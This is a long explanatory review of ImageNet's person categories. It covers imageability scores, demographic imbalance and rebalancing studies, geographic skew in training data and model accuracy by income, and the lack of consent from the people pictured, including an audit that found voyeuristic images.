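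WordNet defines "ancient" as a person who lived in ancient times, and workers gave the label a low score, presumably because nobody has seen such a person. Search engines returned pictures of old artefacts, and the workers who checked them sometimes overlooked the definition and approved objects. These pictures stood out among 142 categories of modern people because of their colours and unusual shapes. The network identified 89% of them, but it had learned to recognise artefacts instead of people.

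High accuracy therefore does not prove that a label is visual. A researcher who pruned the dataset by accuracy alone would keep "ancient" and discard "bridegroom". The experiment also gives only modest support to the imageability scores, but it shows why the team could not just have used a model to choose which labels to keep.

### Daughters, cotters and strangers

Some of the scores are odd. "Daughter" received a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although Yang and colleagues admit that a daughter's appearance distinguishes her only as female. They suggest that workers who have a daughter can picture her immediately. A high score is then a correct answer to the question the workers were asked, but picturing their own daughters doesn't help them tell whether the girl in a stranger's photograph is a daughter.

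Unfamiliar words received imageability scores that were too low. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Psychologists had already found that people rate familiar words as more imageable. Yang and colleagues see some benefit in this, because crowd workers are more likely to mislabel pictures when they don't know the word, so removing obscure categories should make the dataset more accurate. The argument is reasonable, and the low score for "cotter" made no difference, since "peasant" also fell below the cutoff of 4. Scores that are too high do more harm, because they keep labels that no picture can support, whereas scores that are too low remove categories that few people would miss.

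Even a label that can be judged visually can have a misleading set of pictures. "Mother" scored 4.3 for imageability and "beekeeper" scored 4.6, but the pictures mostly show women holding children and people with bees. A search engine would rarely return a photograph of a mother at her office desk, and workers could hardly confirm that she was a mother. The imageability review could not correct this because it kept or removed whole categories, not individual pictures.

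Luccioni and Crawford object to using imageability as the measure. It comes from psycholinguistics, a field they call "quite distinct from computer vision", and they argue that the team adopted it because it put a number on something subjective. Their best evidence is that the 158 labels that were kept include "friend" and "stranger". They ask, "A stranger to whom?" Both words describe a relation between people, which a photograph of one person cannot show.

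Relational labels also cannot be checked from a picture. Every woman is somebody's daughter, and everyone is a stranger to most people, so a worker who accepts "daughter" for a picture of a woman, or "stranger" for a picture of anyone, is never strictly wrong. A classifier that must choose one label per picture also has to treat "friend", "stranger" and "professor" as alternatives, although most professors are also somebody's friend.

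Other surviving labels depend on dates or job titles. Luccioni and Crawford found both "president" and "ex-president" on the list. All the pictures of presidents showed American ones, such as George W. Bush, who has since become an ex-president, though his photographs are the same. "Professor" and "assistant professor" also survived, even though the team's instructions had given "professor" as an example of a word that is only moderately easy to picture. In 2019 Crawford and Paglen had already mocked ImageNet for treating assistant and associate professors as visually distinct categories.

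Yang and colleagues conceded the main point before Luccioni and Crawford raised it. They write that how easily pictures can characterise a concept would be the more relevant measure for a vision dataset. They used imageability as a "surrogate" because researchers accept it and have well-developed procedures for collecting it. Those are reasons of convenience, and whether the measure was good enough depends on how often a concept is easy to imagine but hard to characterise in pictures, or the reverse. Yang and colleagues checked some of the scores by hand and judged them reasonable overall, with a few exceptions that they did not count.

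The team could have run a direct test by mixing photographs of known philanthropists, taken on ordinary occasions, with photographs of other people of similar age and dress, and counting how often workers picked out the philanthropists. Doing this for more than a thousand categories would have been expensive and would have required collecting private facts about the people pictured. Without such a test, a low imageability score is a fairly good reason to drop a label, since few people who cannot imagine a "policyholder" could point to one in a photograph. A high score is a much weaker reason to keep a label, and the 158 remaining categories needed a further check that they did not get.

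Yang and colleagues had doubts about some of the categories they kept. They wondered whether the Queen of England is a suitable category for visual recognition, and whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". The new label would describe what the picture shows instead of making a claim about who someone is. "Daughter" and "stranger" could not be relabelled this way because they have no visible activity to describe.

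## Who is underrepresented in the pictures of people, and can rebalancing fix it?

Removing unsuitable labels from ImageNet did not change who appears in the remaining pictures. In *Auditing ImageNet*, Dulhanty and Wong (2019) made the first demographic count, covering the person subtree of ImageNet-21K and the training pictures of ImageNet-1K, where many people appear incidentally. They used one program to locate faces and another, DEX, to estimate each person's apparent age and gender, because paying crowd workers to go through almost 2.5 million pictures would have cost too much.

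| Share of detected faces | ImageNet-1K | Person subtree of ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 41.6% | 31.1% |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 50.8% | 41.6% |
| Aged 60 or over | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Men aged 15 to 29 (the largest group in both) | 27.1% | 24.6% |

The women in the person subtree also looked younger than the men. About 60% of the female faces appeared to be under 30, compared with 41% of the male faces.

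Some of the most lopsided gender ratios in ImageNet-1K are in categories for animals and clothing rather than people. In four fish categories (barracouta, gar, tench and sturgeon), DEX classed at least 87% of the faces as male, probably because anglers like to pose with their catch. Women dominated clothing categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", and some dog breeds, including the golden retriever (88%).

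### Counting with a biased instrument

DEX makes more mistakes about some groups than others. On one set of test photographs, it got the gender right for 94% of men and 88% of women. On the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits balanced by gender and skin type, it got the gender right for every man but only 69% of women with darker skin. Dulhanty and Wong published these figures and warned that their count of ImageNet would be biased. They offered the count as a baseline for comparison with fairer software.

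Face software such as DEX learns from collections of photographs and tends to misclassify people from groups that are rare in them. A low count of women in ImageNet could therefore mean that few of the pictures show women, or that DEX misclassified some women as men.

On the politicians' portraits, DEX misclassified 16.4% of the women as men but none of the men as women. If it erred equally often on ImageNet-1K, it found only 83.6% of the women there, and a rough correction raises their share from 41.6% to about 50% (41.6 ÷ 0.836). Using the error rates from the other test set gives about 43.5%. For the person subtree, the same two corrections give 37% and 31%. Women are therefore probably underrepresented in the person subtree, but their smaller shortage in ImageNet-1K could be largely due to DEX's errors. The 50% figure is probably too high, since those errors were concentrated among women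 with darker skin, who are far more common in the portraits than in most web photographs.

*Large image datasets* reports a second count of ImageNet-1K, made with different software, which found 73,746 male and 26,840 female faces (27% female). The average age was 33 for the men and 26 for the women. Both counts found more men, but their figures for the share of women differ by 15 percentage points. Prabhu and Birhane took this disagreement as a sign of how unreliable such software is on unfamiliar pictures.

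Newer software has reduced the problem without removing it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures. In a check on 648 pictures, the software never confused men with women. For race and ethnicity, its labels matched those of human judges about as well as the judges' labels matched each other (0.64 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the main remaining limit is that people disagree about what they see.

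### The manual count

Yang and colleagues, from the ImageNet team, tried using a face detector to find the people in the pictures but decided against it, because a detector that works best on one group would distort the count. They had crowd workers look at the pictures instead. From the categories that had passed both earlier reviews, for offensiveness and imageability, they kept the 139 with at least 100 pictures and drew 100 at random from each, 13,900 in all.

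US anti-discrimination law protects many attributes, including religion, disability and national origin, but the team considered only three of them visible in a photograph.

| Attribute | Groups |
|---|---|
| Perceived gender | male, female, unsure |
| Skin colour | light, medium, dark |
| Perceived age | under 18, 18–40, 40–65, over 65 |

"Unsure" covered unclear pictures and people whose appearance did not fit the other two groups. The team made its three skin-colour groups by merging the six levels of a dermatological scale.

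Each worker picked out everyone in the picture who looked like a member of the category, then ticked the groups those people belonged to. The answers described the whole picture, so a photograph of a man and a woman could count as both male and female. A group counted only if it was ticked by at least two workers and by at least half of those who saw the picture. Two workers were enough to settle 70.8% of the pictures, and four settled 97.3%. The study collected 109,545 judgments.

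To check the workers, the team mixed in pictures for which it had already decided the correct answers. It scored each response by its overlap with those answers:

overlap = groups in both the worker's answer and the correct answer ÷ groups in either

Suppose a picture shows a dark-skinned woman and a light-skinned girl. The correct answer is dark, light, female, adult and child. A worker who mistakes the girl for an adult ticks only dark, light, female and adult. Four groups appear in both answers and five appear in at least one, so the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8.

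The team discarded everything from workers whose average overlap was below 0.5, which is a lenient limit. If the correct answer is male, light and adult, and a worker answers male, medium and adult, two of the four groups named appear in both answers, so the overlap is exactly 0.5. Someone who misjudged skin colour in every such picture could still pass. The agreement rule would catch many of these mistakes, but not those that several workers shared.

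The results showed fewer women than men overall, although some categories were mostly female. People with dark skin made up 6.2% of the average category. They were common in only a few, including "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%), both of which fit a stereotype. "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its pictures show Michelle Obama, who was First Lady when the team was building ImageNet. Without these three categories, the average would be about 5.2%. Sharlach adds that adults over 40 were also underrepresented in most categories.

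Calling a group "underrepresented" implies a comparison with some population, and the study does not settle on one. The proportion of people with dark skin is different in Norway, Brazil and Nigeria, and many of the pictures come from Europe and the United States. Comparisons are easier for occupations. Sharlach gives the example of "programmer", where about 10% of the people pictured may be women, compared with about 20% of programmers in the United States, which would make the pictures more imbalanced than the occupation itself.

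### How the balancing would work

Yang and colleagues proposed a website that would supply a more even selection of pictures from any category. This is demographic balancing, which means removing pictures of the larger groups until the rest match a chosen distribution. It would work in four steps:

1. The user chooses a category, one attribute, at least two of its groups and the share each group should have.
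2. The tool checks that the category has at least ten pictures of each chosen group, and refuses the request if it does not.
3. It withholds 10% of the pictures of the smallest group.
4. It removes pictures of the other groups until the shares are right.

Take a category with 80 pictures of men and 20 of women, and a user who wants equal numbers.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
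| After withholding 10% of the smaller group | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| After cutting the larger group to match | 18 | 18 | 36 |

The user receives 36 of the 100 pictures. An even split leaves 0.9 × the size of the smallest group × the number of groups, so fewer pictures remain when the smallest group is smaller. A target closer to the original proportions keeps more of them. If "programmer" had 90 pictures of men and 10 of women, an even split would leave 18 pictures, while a split of 80% to 20%, close to that among US programmers, would leave 45 (36 men and 9 women).

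The withheld 10% is a privacy measure. Without it, balancing men and women would mean removing only pictures of men, so anyone who compared the balanced set with the original would know that every missing person was labelled male. That could hurt a woman whom the workers had labelled male by mistake. Requiring two groups has a similar purpose, since a request for women alone would produce a list of everyone labelled female.

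These rules give weak protection. In the example, 62 of the 64 missing pictures show men, so guessing "male" would still be right 97% of the time. The published rules also set no limit on how uneven a request may be, and a request for 99% women would come close to the forbidden list.

Yang and colleagues estimated that the tool could offer an even split by gender in 131 of the 139 categories, by skin colour in 117, and by age (leaving out children) in 81. But a category that passes the ten-picture test may still shrink a great deal. The categories kept after the imageability review have about 850 pictures on average. If 6.2% of those, about 52, show someone with dark skin, the tool would return 47 pictures for each of the three skin-colour groups, or 141 in total, about a sixth of the category.

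### What to balance, and what to keep secret

The team left the target distribution to the user. Someone who wants a model to recognise an activity equally well for men and women might choose equal numbers of each, while someone who wants pictures that reflect the actual workforce might use census figures. Yang told Sharlach that the team did not want to prescribe a correct balance, noting that the distribution of skin colours differs between countries. This is sensible, because no single distribution suits every purpose, but it also means that two researchers could both report using "balanced ImageNet" after training on quite different pictures.

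The tool would balance only one attribute at a time, because balancing two would leave too few pictures. If a category of 850 pictures had 10% women and 6.2% people with dark skin, and gender and skin color were unrelated, only about five pictures would show dark-skinned women, fewer than the minimum of ten. But balancing one attribute can make another more uneven. Since the women in the person subtree look younger than the men, a set with equal numbers of women and men would usually contain a larger share of young people than before.

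Yang and colleagues decided not to publish the workers' answers for each picture, which would have let researchers make their own selections. A wrong label for gender, skin colour or age could distress the person in the photograph, and nobody had asked these people how they describe themselves. The makers of some later datasets did ask the people pictured.

The team acknowledges that this decision has a drawback. Even with a balanced set of pictures, a researcher can't find out whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men without knowing which test pictures show women. The team had written that studying how the imbalance affects models would be impossible without such labels for individual pictures. One compromise would have been to keep the labels private, run other researchers' models on the pictures and publish only the error rates for each group, much as the ImageNet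 Challenge scored its entries against secret test labels.

### A tool that never appeared

In September 2019 Yang and colleagues wrote that they were building the website and would release it after collecting the remaining labels. They had labelled only 13,900 of the roughly 134,000 pictures in the surviving categories. In February 2020 Sharlach wrote that ImageNet would "soon" reappear with the tool included. The article showed an animation described as a "conceptual representation" of the tool.

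The team apparently never released the balancing tool. In March 2021 it announced a new ImageNet website and dataset, reporting the removal of person categories and a version of ImageNet-1K with blurred faces, but did not mention balancing (ImageNet, 2021). The 2021 release therefore left the mix of people in the remaining person categories unchanged. In August 2026 the project page of Yang and colleagues still listed only the paper, and the team has given no public reason for the tool's absence.

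### Does balancing make models fairer?

Nobody could test the tool, but researchers have tried the same method on other datasets. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Its training set had 16,225 pictures of men and 6,601 of women, and some objects appeared mostly with one gender. They removed pictures until each object appeared about equally often with men and women, which left 3,078 pictures of each gender.

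They then measured how much a model's answers reveal about gender. The model named only the objects in a picture, and a second program predicted from its output whether the picture showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right half the time. Even correct object labels give some clue to gender, so Wang and colleagues calculated how often the program would be right if the model were equally accurate but made its mistakes at random. They call the excess over that figure bias amplification.

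| COCO training set | Correct guesses from the model's output | Expected with random mistakes | Bias amplification | Object recognition score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points | 58.2 |
| Balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points | 48.2 |

Balancing reduced how much the model's output revealed about gender by about seven points. But the model still exaggerated the connection between objects and gender as much as before, and it performed worse at its task because it had only about a quarter of the training pictures. The same test on imSitu, a dataset of labelled actions, gave a similar result.

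Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns from things nobody labelled. For example, even if equal numbers of men and women are cooking in the pictures, children may often be present too, and the model may learn to connect children with cooking. Since children appear more often with women across the dataset, it will then predict cooking too often for women. Balancing would prevent this only if someone labelled and balanced everything that correlates with gender, and *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) argues that such cues are so widespread that removing them is largely infeasible. Wang and colleagues got better results by training the model to do its task while hiding gender from a second program. This cut the amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

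One limitation is that all the models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and balancing COCO could not undo anything that network had already learned about men and women.

Balancing looks more useful in *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of over 150 models trained from scratch. The models were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and each processed a billion examples. One test used 8,000 pictures from ImageNet-1K to check whether a model leaned towards "man" or "woman" in general. Balancing reduced this lean, even when only the last tenth of the training used balanced data. It also weakened the models' associations between gender and occupations, but more gradually, as they trained longer on balanced data. Balancing removed only about 10% of the examples, far less than in COCO. Even so, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues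 conclude that balancing is "insufficient" to make the models behave fairly in use.

Girrbach and colleagues provide further evidence that training data affect the associations models learn. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and compared how often each word appeared with pictures of women in LAION-400M with how strongly models trained on that or similar data associated it with women. The first measure predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in the second. This is a correlation, and the study did not test whether balancing the data changes the associations. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

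Another aim of balancing is to make a model equally accurate for everyone, but the evidence on whether this works is conflicting. Rolf, Worledge and Recht (2021), in *Representation Matters*, found that the make-up of the training data was the most consistent influence on how well models perform for each group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that the effect of balancing depends on the groups. They trained models on datasets of constant size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In some cases, a model performed equally well on a group whether its training data contained only that group or none of it.

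Their explanation is that the effect of balancing depends on how a pretrained model represents pictures internally, as long lists of numbers. If pictures of two groups with the same correct label get similar numbers, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other, so the balance hardly matters. The model needs examples of both groups when the numbers differ a lot. In two large models for chest X-rays, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle or procedure of the X-ray improved accuracy by two to three percentage points. The effects were larger in models trained from scratch.

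Some gaps in performance between groups do not come from unequal numbers of pictures. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, varied the mix of patients in training data for recognising skin cancer. Differences in performance between men and women came mainly from the mix, but the models did best on younger patients whatever the mix was, so adding more pictures of older patients would not have closed the age gap.

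In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared methods for reducing bias on six datasets with demographic labels, tuning the ordinary model as carefully as the alternatives. Resampling, which changes how often a model sees each group, narrowed the gap between groups on only one dataset and improved results for the worst-served group on two. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training pictures and ignores demographics, narrowed the gap on two datasets. It improved results for the worst-served group on five and left them unchanged on the sixth.

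ImageNet's version of balancing would also have left models with less training data, because it could only delete pictures. In their experiments, Alloula and colleagues replaced each picture they removed from one group with a picture of the other, so the amount of training data stayed the same. Yang and colleagues considered collecting more pictures of the smaller groups but doubted that it would help, since they would have had to use the same kind of search engines that had produced the imbalance.

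## Which parts of the world are missing, and does it matter?

ImageNet represents places unevenly, as well as people. This affects pictures of objects and events too, because a stove, a bar of soap or a wedding can look different from one country to another. ImageNet does not record which country each picture comes from, so Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, inferred it from accompanying text and information attached to the web addresses. They did the same for Open Images, a Google collection of about 9 million web pictures.

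| Share of pictures with a known country | ImageNet-21K (Fall 2011) | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | over 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

China and India have more than a third of the world's people. Britain was among the countries with the most pictures in ImageNet, but the paper gives no total for Europe. In Open Images, 60% of the pictures came from six countries in North America and Europe.

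The method found a country for about 2 million of the Open Images pictures and for a smaller proportion of ImageNet's. If American pictures carry location information more often than others, the 45% figure is too high. But the error would have to be enormous for India's and China's true shares of the pictures to be close to their shares of the world's population. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern using the locations that the photo-sharing site Flickr stores for its pictures. Its maps of ImageNet (apparently ImageNet-1K, since it cites the paper on the Challenge) show few pictures from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia.

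### Bridegrooms in chain mail

To test whether the imbalance affects models, Shankar and colleagues asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for pictures matching a list of labels, showing people from a community the workers identified with. The workers could not find pictures for some labels, such as "infielder", a position in baseball. For "bridegroom", they found pictures that appeared to show Indian traditions.

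A model trained on ImageNet-1K was far less likely to recognise these bridegrooms than the ones in the standard test pictures. It often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour, and sometimes "academic gown" or "vestment". The cause of these mistakes is unclear. The clothes seem the obvious reason, but when the researchers mapped which parts of a picture had most influenced the model, the maps highlighted the face in every case they looked at. Such maps are only a rough guide to how a model works.

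The paper reports the model's confidence in graphs and gives no accuracy figures. The workers also found their pictures through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have missed the pictures that are hardest for software to classify. A second experiment compared pictures of bridegrooms from different countries. The model's confidence was high for the United States and Australia and much more variable for Ethiopia and Pakistan. This model was trained on Open Images, so the result is evidence about web pictures in general, not about ImageNet.

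### Household objects and income

DeVries and colleagues at Facebook avoided web search by using photographs from Dollar Street, a project in which the Swedish foundation Gapminder sends photographers into homes around the world to record everyday life at different incomes. The test covered 117 kinds of household item from 264 homes in 54 countries. Gapminder had estimated what each family consumes per month, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

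In February 2019 the researchers ran the photographs through commercial recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and through one model trained on public data. An answer counted as correct if a human judge thought any of the system's top five guesses matched the label. All six systems did better on photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso.

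DeVries and colleagues saw two causes when they looked at the photographs. First, the objects look different. The systems labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home "food", "cheese" and "bread", while one of them labelled soap in a British home "soap dispenser". Second, the surroundings differ. A model trained mostly on photographs of toothbrushes in bathrooms loses a useful clue when a family without a bathroom keeps its toothbrushes elsewhere. The researchers did not measure how much each cause contributes, which would take something like photographing the same toothbrush in many different rooms.

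They trace both problems to how researchers collect training pictures. Few of the pictures come from poorer regions, and most collections start from English words. The same Flickr search in English and in Hindi returned visibly different results, and an Indian wedding looks little like an American one. ImageNet's makers translated their queries into other languages, but none of those languages was Indian or African.

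Some of the gap comes from Dollar Street's labels, which often describe what an object is for. In some poorer homes, "refrigerator" refers to pots and pans used to keep things cool. If people clean their teeth with their fingers, a photograph of a hand may be labeled "toothbrush", and a system that correctly answers "hand" is marked wrong. DeVries and colleagues mention only a few such classes, so the labeling problem probably explains a small part of their result, but it affects every later study that uses the same labels.

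### Photographs taken to order

Both of the main responses used specially taken photographs instead of images found by web search. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) turned Gapminder's project into a dataset for training and testing models. It has 38,479 photographs of 289 subjects from 404 homes in 63 countries, including homes without internet access. Professional and volunteer photographers spent up to a day in each home. The families signed consent forms and received no money, though a photographer could offer a small gift such as a family portrait. None of the homes are in Oceania, including Australia.

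Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 of Dollar Street's subjects to categories in ImageNet-1K and tested seven kinds of model trained on ImageNet-1K. They then trained one of these models, a ResNet, further on Dollar Street, keeping each family's photographs together in either the training set or the test set.

| Monthly income | Top-5 accuracy, trained on ImageNet-1K (average) | After further training on Dollar Street |
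|---|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0% | about 75% |
| $200–684 | 34.1% | about 75% |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% | about 75% |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% | about 75% |

The Dollar Street results are the most direct evidence that models trained on ImageNet-1K do worse on poorer homes, but the size of the gap is less certain. Even for the richest homes, accuracy was only 57.4% with five guesses allowed, probably because Dollar Street's subjects fit ImageNet's categories badly. Further training would have taught the ResNet the new labels as well as the look of poorer homes.

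For *GeoDE* (2023), Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues commissioned new photographs through Appen, a company that organises paid online work. More than 4,500 people in six regions supplied 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, in roughly equal numbers for each region and object. The pictures had to be well lit, with the object filling at least a quarter of the frame and preferably no people in view. The team received too few pictures of stoves until it explained that any cooking surface would count. Each picture cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a collection the size of ImageNet-1K would cost about $1.5 million, and one the size of the full ImageNet about $15 million.

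The team started with a network that had learned visual features from Flickr pictures without people. It trained the network's final layer on 38,353 pictures from matching categories, apparently in the full ImageNet set. For comparison, it replaced 29,820 of these with the same number of GeoDE pictures. It also tested a version of CLIP trained on web pictures from outside ImageNet.

| Accuracy on GeoDE | Africa | East Asia | Europe | Gap between Europe and Africa |
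|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures only | 62.7% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 7.2 points |
| Mostly GeoDE pictures | 86.7% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 3.3 points |
| CLIP | 78.7% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 7.1 points |

The GeoDE pictures more than halved the gap, but accuracy for Europe also rose by 20 points. Europe was already well represented in ImageNet, so most of the improvement must have come from training on the same plain kind of photograph as the test used. Two other results suggest that geography also contributed. When the team added pictures from one region at a time, accuracy rose more for that region than for Europe. Average accuracy on 13 kinds of object in Dollar Street also rose, from 60% to 69%, although accuracy on "stove" and "dustbin" fell.

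The gap in CLIP's accuracy between regions varies by object. The model recognised 88% of fences in Europe but only about 60% of those in Africa and Southeast Asia. For stoves, its accuracy was 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia.

### Did progress on ImageNet narrow the gap?

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether the problem shrinks as models improve, using 98 models, from early ones to large versions of CLIP. For each percentage point that models gained on ImageNet-1K, they gained only about half a point on Dollar Street. They gained about 1.4 points on standard tests of how well a model handles unfamiliar pictures, such as sketches and objects in odd positions.

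Better models also had a wider accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street, because accuracy for Europe rose almost twice as fast. The gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best, but that comparison is somewhat misleading because a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. The older ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model had 17.0. On GeoDE, accuracy for the two regions improved at similar rates, and progress on ImageNet did not predict a narrower gap. These results suggest that progress on ImageNet did not close the gap and may have widened it for the kinds of home in Dollar Street.

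Larger models and more training data didn't narrow the accuracy gap between regions, but retraining did. Richards and colleagues took a model pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street, which cut the gap on Dollar Street from 17.1 to 5.5 points. It also cut the gap on GeoDE from 4.9 to 1.6 points, although the retraining used no GeoDE pictures. The GeoDE result is stronger evidence than the more even accuracy Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found within Dollar Street, because a model can't do better on GeoDE just by learning Dollar Street's labels.

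These studies show that ImageNet is geographically skewed and that models trained on it do worse on pictures from poorer places, but not that ImageNet is worse than other web collections. CLIP's gap on GeoDE was almost the same as the ImageNet-trained model's, and Open Images has nearly as few pictures from India and China. None of the studies changed where ImageNet's pictures came from while keeping the style of photograph the same, though the experiment that added one GeoDE region at a time comes closest.

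### Models since 2025

The gap on household photographs has narrowed slowly in newer models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for Meta's model of the same name, which learns from pictures without labels or captions, and for two predecessors. The test follows an earlier protocol based on Dollar Street.

| Model | Low income | High income | Gap | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
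| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

Some of this narrowing may just be because scores for rich homes have little room left to rise. They went up by 0.4 points between DINOv2 and DINOv3, while scores for poor homes went up by 2.2.

DeVries and colleagues had suggested training in several languages, an idea that Google's SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, partly tests. Google added captions in other languages to the English ones to make the model more culturally diverse. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), the model became much better at identifying the region a photograph came from. But the largest difference in accuracy between income levels on Dollar Street was still 28 to 33 points, depending on the version, and at most 1.6 points smaller than in earlier SigLIP models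 of the same size and resolution. SigLIP 2 differs from its predecessor in other ways too, so the result does not isolate the effect of language, but it gives little reason to think that multilingual captions are enough.

The same models recognised 91% to 96% of the objects in GeoDE but only 50% to 57% of those in Dollar Street. GeoDE's contributors photographed single, well-lit objects with a phone app, and probably few of them came from the poorest households. A developer who tested only on GeoDE could conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

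More recent work also finds income gaps. On a set of 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, *STAMP* (2026) found that better models improved results for all income groups, but by more percentage points for higher-income homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) reports that CLIP still matches Dollar Street photographs to their labels better as income rises. It also tests captions that describe what an object is used for, which make more sense for objects such as a pot that serves as a refrigerator.

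Multimodal language models, which take both text and pictures, have been tested on other tasks. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) compared four models' judgments of whether streets look safe with people's ratings. LLaVA's score for identifying safe streets fell from 71.2% in the richer countries of the Global North to 41.8% in the Global South, and the other three models showed similar drops. The models tended to call streets safe too readily, which lowers the score more in cities where people rated fewer streets as safe. Part of the drop may therefore come from the mix of ratings rather than difficulty understanding the pictures.

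Programs that generate pictures also have regional problems. *GeoDiv* (2026) found that four image generators consistently depicted India, Nigeria and Colombia as poor and badly maintained. But *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) found no large differences between continents in how well a video generator depicted tourist attractions. That study covered only eight attractions in Africa, and famous sights, unlike poor families' kitchens, are presumably well photographed wherever they are.

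Accuracy is not always highest for Europe. *Polytropos* (2026) reports 80% accuracy for East Asia, 55% for Europe and 25% for the Americas in a test of identifying the culture that produced a museum object from its picture.

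## What has been done about people pictured without consent?

Nobody asked the people pictured in ImageNet for permission, and better labels or a more even mix of people would not change that. *Large image datasets*, by Prabhu and Birhane, centres on this problem. It starts from medicine and psychology, where researchers have long needed a person's informed consent before using data about them, including photographs. The principle goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. Prabhu and Birhane list six large image collections, including ImageNet and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of more than 300 million pictures. They put the number of pictures used with consent at zero for all six. Computer scientists often describe such pictures as "in the wild", which Prabhu and Birhane call "often a euphemism for without consent".

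Some later collections use pictures with a Creative Commons licence, which lets strangers reuse a work. Prabhu and Birhane do not accept this as consent. The licence covers only copyright, so it does not provide the consent of the person in the picture. They cite a 2007 dispute, *Chang versus Virgin Mobile*, over the phone company's use of a schoolgirl's photograph on a billboard.

The most concrete harm Prabhu and Birhane describe is that strangers can identify the people pictured. For a small fee, anyone can submit a face to a search engine that looks for other pictures of the same person. Using such services, Prabhu and Birhane easily identified people in ImageNet's voyeuristic pictures. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors. A stranger could blackmail them, or expose a sex worker in a country where sex work is a crime. Prabhu and Birhane kept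 the details private to avoid drawing attention to the victims, so outsiders cannot check how many people they identified.

Part of this risk would exist without ImageNet, because the photographs were already online. But someone who deletes a picture from the web cannot delete it from the copies of ImageNet on researchers' computers. Prabhu and Birhane also hold ImageNet partly responsible for a culture that treats photographs of people as free raw material. They mention Clearview AI, a company that gathered over 3 billion photographs from the web and provided face recognition to police forces. ImageNet's influence here is harder to establish, since the company could have collected those pictures without its example.

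They also object to using models trained on such pictures, which they compare to wearing blood diamonds. To illustrate this, they used an online art tool with a model trained on ImageNet to make an image combining the categories "bikini", "brassiere" and "comic book". None of the volunteers who commented on the image guessed what had gone into it. Their objection is to benefiting from a wrong, so it would apply even if nobody could recognise the people in the original pictures.

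### Voyeuristic pictures in ImageNet-1K

Prabhu and Birhane could not look through ImageNet-1K's 1.3 million pictures by hand, so they narrowed the search with software. One program estimated how likely each picture was to be a drawing, a pornographic cartoon, pornography, "sexy" or neutral. They added the probabilities of the three sexual classes to give each picture a score from 0 to 1, then averaged the scores for each category. A second program grouped the 1,000 categories by average score and by the estimated gender of the people in them.

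They singled out five categories: "bikini" (0.86), two kinds of one-piece swimsuit (0.80 and 0.77), "miniskirt" (0.62) and "brassiere" (0.61). Five volunteers searched the roughly 7,000 pictures in these categories for voyeuristic beach photographs, pictures taken up women's skirts, exposed private parts and pornography. A picture counted only if all five agreed on its type. They found 61 (a summary in the same paper gives 62), including 24 voyeuristic beach photographs in "bikini".

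This is about one picture in 22,000, but it is a minimum, because the volunteers had to be unanimous and searched only a few categories closely. Prabhu and Birhane mention, for example, an explicit picture under "kimono" that turned out to be by the photographer Nobuyoshi Araki. Possessing even a digital copy would be illegal in some countries.

A score for sexual content also doesn't measure whether people in ordinary pictures consented. The audit found infants or children in 30 categories, including "crib", "bib" and "sunscreen", and European data protection law gives children special protection. Face-detection software found people in 83,436 pictures in total, and the lack of consent is a problem in all of them.

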